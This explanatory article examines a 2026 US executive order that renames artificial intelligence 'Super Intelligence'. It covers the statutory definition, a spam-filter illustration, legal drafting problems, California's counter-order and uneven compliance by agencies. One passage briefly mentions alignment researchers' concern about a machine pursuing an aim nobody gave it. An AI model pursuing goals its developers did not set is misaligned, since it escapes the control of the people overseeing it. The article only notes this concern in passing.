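The rule against acknowledging the old name can't be as strict in practice as it sounds, because an official who wants to know what counts as Super Intelligence has to look up "artificial intelligence" in the statute book. The order also sets no date for the switch. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) observes that a government page can therefore still say "AI" without missing a deadline.

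The order justifies the change on the grounds that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc, the fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. John McCarthy introduced the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors supposed that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and they listed self-improvement among the topics for the summer. Current systems far exceed what anyone could build in 1955, but it is much less clear that they exceed what McCarthy envisioned.

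On the same day, six technology executives signed an agreement with the White House. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that this accord was separate from the order, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, also treats them as two documents. Stanciuc instead describes the signatures as part of the order, which would suggest that the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brockman of OpenAI, had endorsed the new name. Robles also reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The executives could have signed the accord because they wanted good relations with the government, without caring what it calls the technology.

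Kratsios's 60 days ended on 28 November, and no proposed definition seems to have become public. Giella's article, published eight days later, still gives the definition borrowed from the existing law and mentions no replacement. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to send his text to the president but didn't require him to publish it.

### A spam filter as Super Intelligence

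An ordinary spam filter shows how far the official term is from the philosophers' term. Suppose engineers train a filter on 10,000 old emails, 4,000 of them marked as spam by people. The program counts words and finds "lottery" in 200 of the spam messages and 6 of the others, so about 97% of the messages containing the word were spam. When a new message mentions a lottery, the filter predicts that it is probably spam and moves it to the junk folder.

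A spam filter that uses word counts meets the definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order. The definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The filter's owners have given it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It makes a prediction about each message and a decision that changes the mailbox, which is a virtual environment. The law adds that AI systems perceive their surroundings, turn what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options. The filter reads messages, builds a table of word counts and uses it to choose a folder.

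The filter is nowhere near a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires outperforming the best people in practically every field. It cannot write an email, and anyone who can read would make fewer mistakes, though they would work more slowly. The official term doesn't cover all software. For example, a program that followed a hand-written rule to delete every message containing "lottery" would probably fall outside the definition, since it builds no model from what it reads.

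The table applies the definitions to this filter and to an imagined program that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but can do nothing else.

| Source of the definition | What the term covers | Spam filter | Diagnosis program |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Systems dramatically more capable than AGI | No | No |
| Sutskever, 2025 | A mind that can learn to do any job | No | No |
| Meta, 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way | No | No |
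| Microsoft, 2025 | Very advanced AI that serves people, usually in one field | No | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Executive order, 2026 | Everything federal law calls AI | Yes | Yes |

The official definition may also exclude some of what Bostrom had in mind. He allowed for a superintelligence made of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which is hardly a machine-based system. The law also refers to objectives set by people, which fits poorly with the case that worries alignment researchers most, a machine that pursues an aim nobody gave it. Congress did not write the definition with such a machine in mind, though a court would probably decide that the machine's developers had set it some objective, even if it was pursuing another.

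### What the new name could do to laws

For now, the order changes no law. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* calls the immediate change "linguistic". She is concerned that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that sometimes refer to the same systems. If a hospital requires its lawyers to review every contract for "AI" and then receives a federal notice about "SI tools", somebody has to know that the rule applies. Wiley Rein expects similar trouble where federal documents diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

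A new legal definition would matter more, and its effect would depend on how Congress wrote it. Congress could replace the name in existing laws without changing what they cover, though this would still take a great deal of redrafting. Wiley Rein expects the affected laws to include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds computer chips and research. Congress could instead define Super Intelligence as only the most capable systems and delete the old definition of AI. Laws that depend on the old definition might then no longer cover ordinary programs, such as one that ranks job applicants. Or Congress could keep the definition of AI and add a narrow one for Super Intelligence, which would give regulators a legal term for the systems that Sanders and Casar want to stop.

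Bills that use the word will need their own definitions. If Congress wrote the order's definition into law for general use and later passed a one-line ban on developing Super Intelligence, the ban, read literally, would make it a crime to improve a spam filter. Judges would look for a more sensible reading, but a company on trial could argue that the law was too unclear to punish anyone. A careful drafter can avoid this legal problem by adding a paragraph that defines the term. The political confusion is harder to avoid, because opponents of a ban on superintelligence can now cite the government's own definition to say that it would outlaw email filters and weather forecasts.

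Spelling does not reliably distinguish the meanings. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump writes it as two capitalised words. The two spellings sound the same in speech, and even people who object to the official meaning do not always use the one-word spelling for the other.

### California, Congress and federal websites

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a counter-order on 30 September, one day after Trump's order. Giella reports that it requires state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, so they must now deal with state and federal governments that are under orders to use different names. The counter-order was partly a political gesture by Newsom, a Democrat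 and an opponent of the president, but it also has a practical justification, because California's AI laws use the old term and state agencies have to enforce them.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not comply. He wrote that from next year it would not use "SI" unless it was referring to a large language model "close to" or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu wrote the term as two words but gave it the older meaning. A president cannot order Congress to change its vocabulary, so whether he is right depends on whether most members agree with him. His version would also solve the drafting problem, though "close to" would need to be defined.

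Trump has been stricter about compliance than his order is. On 8 October he posted that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) cited an Axios report that the White House was still using the term. The menu on the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the president's priorities.

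Officials have adopted the new name more readily when naming something new. By 4 October the president had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had called it the "AI Force" in September. NIST also renamed its centre for testing AI.

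Giella found that officials mostly complied with the order, but with uneven results. On its page about Pax Silica, an agreement to protect the supply of materials and equipment for AI, the State Department calls the agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including AXIS (AI-extended Interfacial Separations). The scientists had presumably named their projects before the order.

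These examples are better evidence of slow bureaucratic change than of resistance. They also show that staff are treating the two terms as synonyms, as the order says they are.

### The case for the name and the case against it

Trump's complaint about "artificial" has some basis in English, where the word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. McCarthy's term makes sense only with the second meaning, but a listener could reasonably hear the first and so underestimate the technology. That is a reason to drop "artificial" but not to add "super", since a name such as "machine intelligence" would remove the ambiguity without claiming anything about how intelligent the machine is.

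Guy Zidkia, the head of the software company mylo AI, offered Giella a different defence. He uses "superintelligence" much as Bostrom does, and thinks the official name "acknowledges the direction" in which the industry is moving. The most advanced systems already outperform most people at many tasks, so calling them "super" is not absurd. But the order applies the name equally to systems that aren't moving in that direction, such as the spam filter, so the name is wrong for most of the systems it covers.

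Some experts similarly consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it an existing term of art. That existing meaning makes this change different from Trump's other new names. When he renamed the Gulf of Mexico, both names referred to the same water, and no other gulf was already called the Gulf of America. Officials who want to discuss superintelligence in its earlier sense now need another word.

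*Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (David Litt, 2026) argues that everyday language about AI already stresses intelligence too much and artifice too little. The word "artificial" at least reminds people that somebody made the system and can be held responsible for what it does. A Super Intelligence that wrongly rejects a loan application may sound harder to argue with than a computer program that does the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new name has this effect. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people the same account of a faulty decision with one name or the other, and ask how much they trust the system and whom they blame.

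The name might also make people more nervous, the opposite of what its author wanted. Trump came close to acknowledging this on 4 December, when he again praised "super intelligence" as the more accurate term. "Sometimes it might be too super," he added. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."
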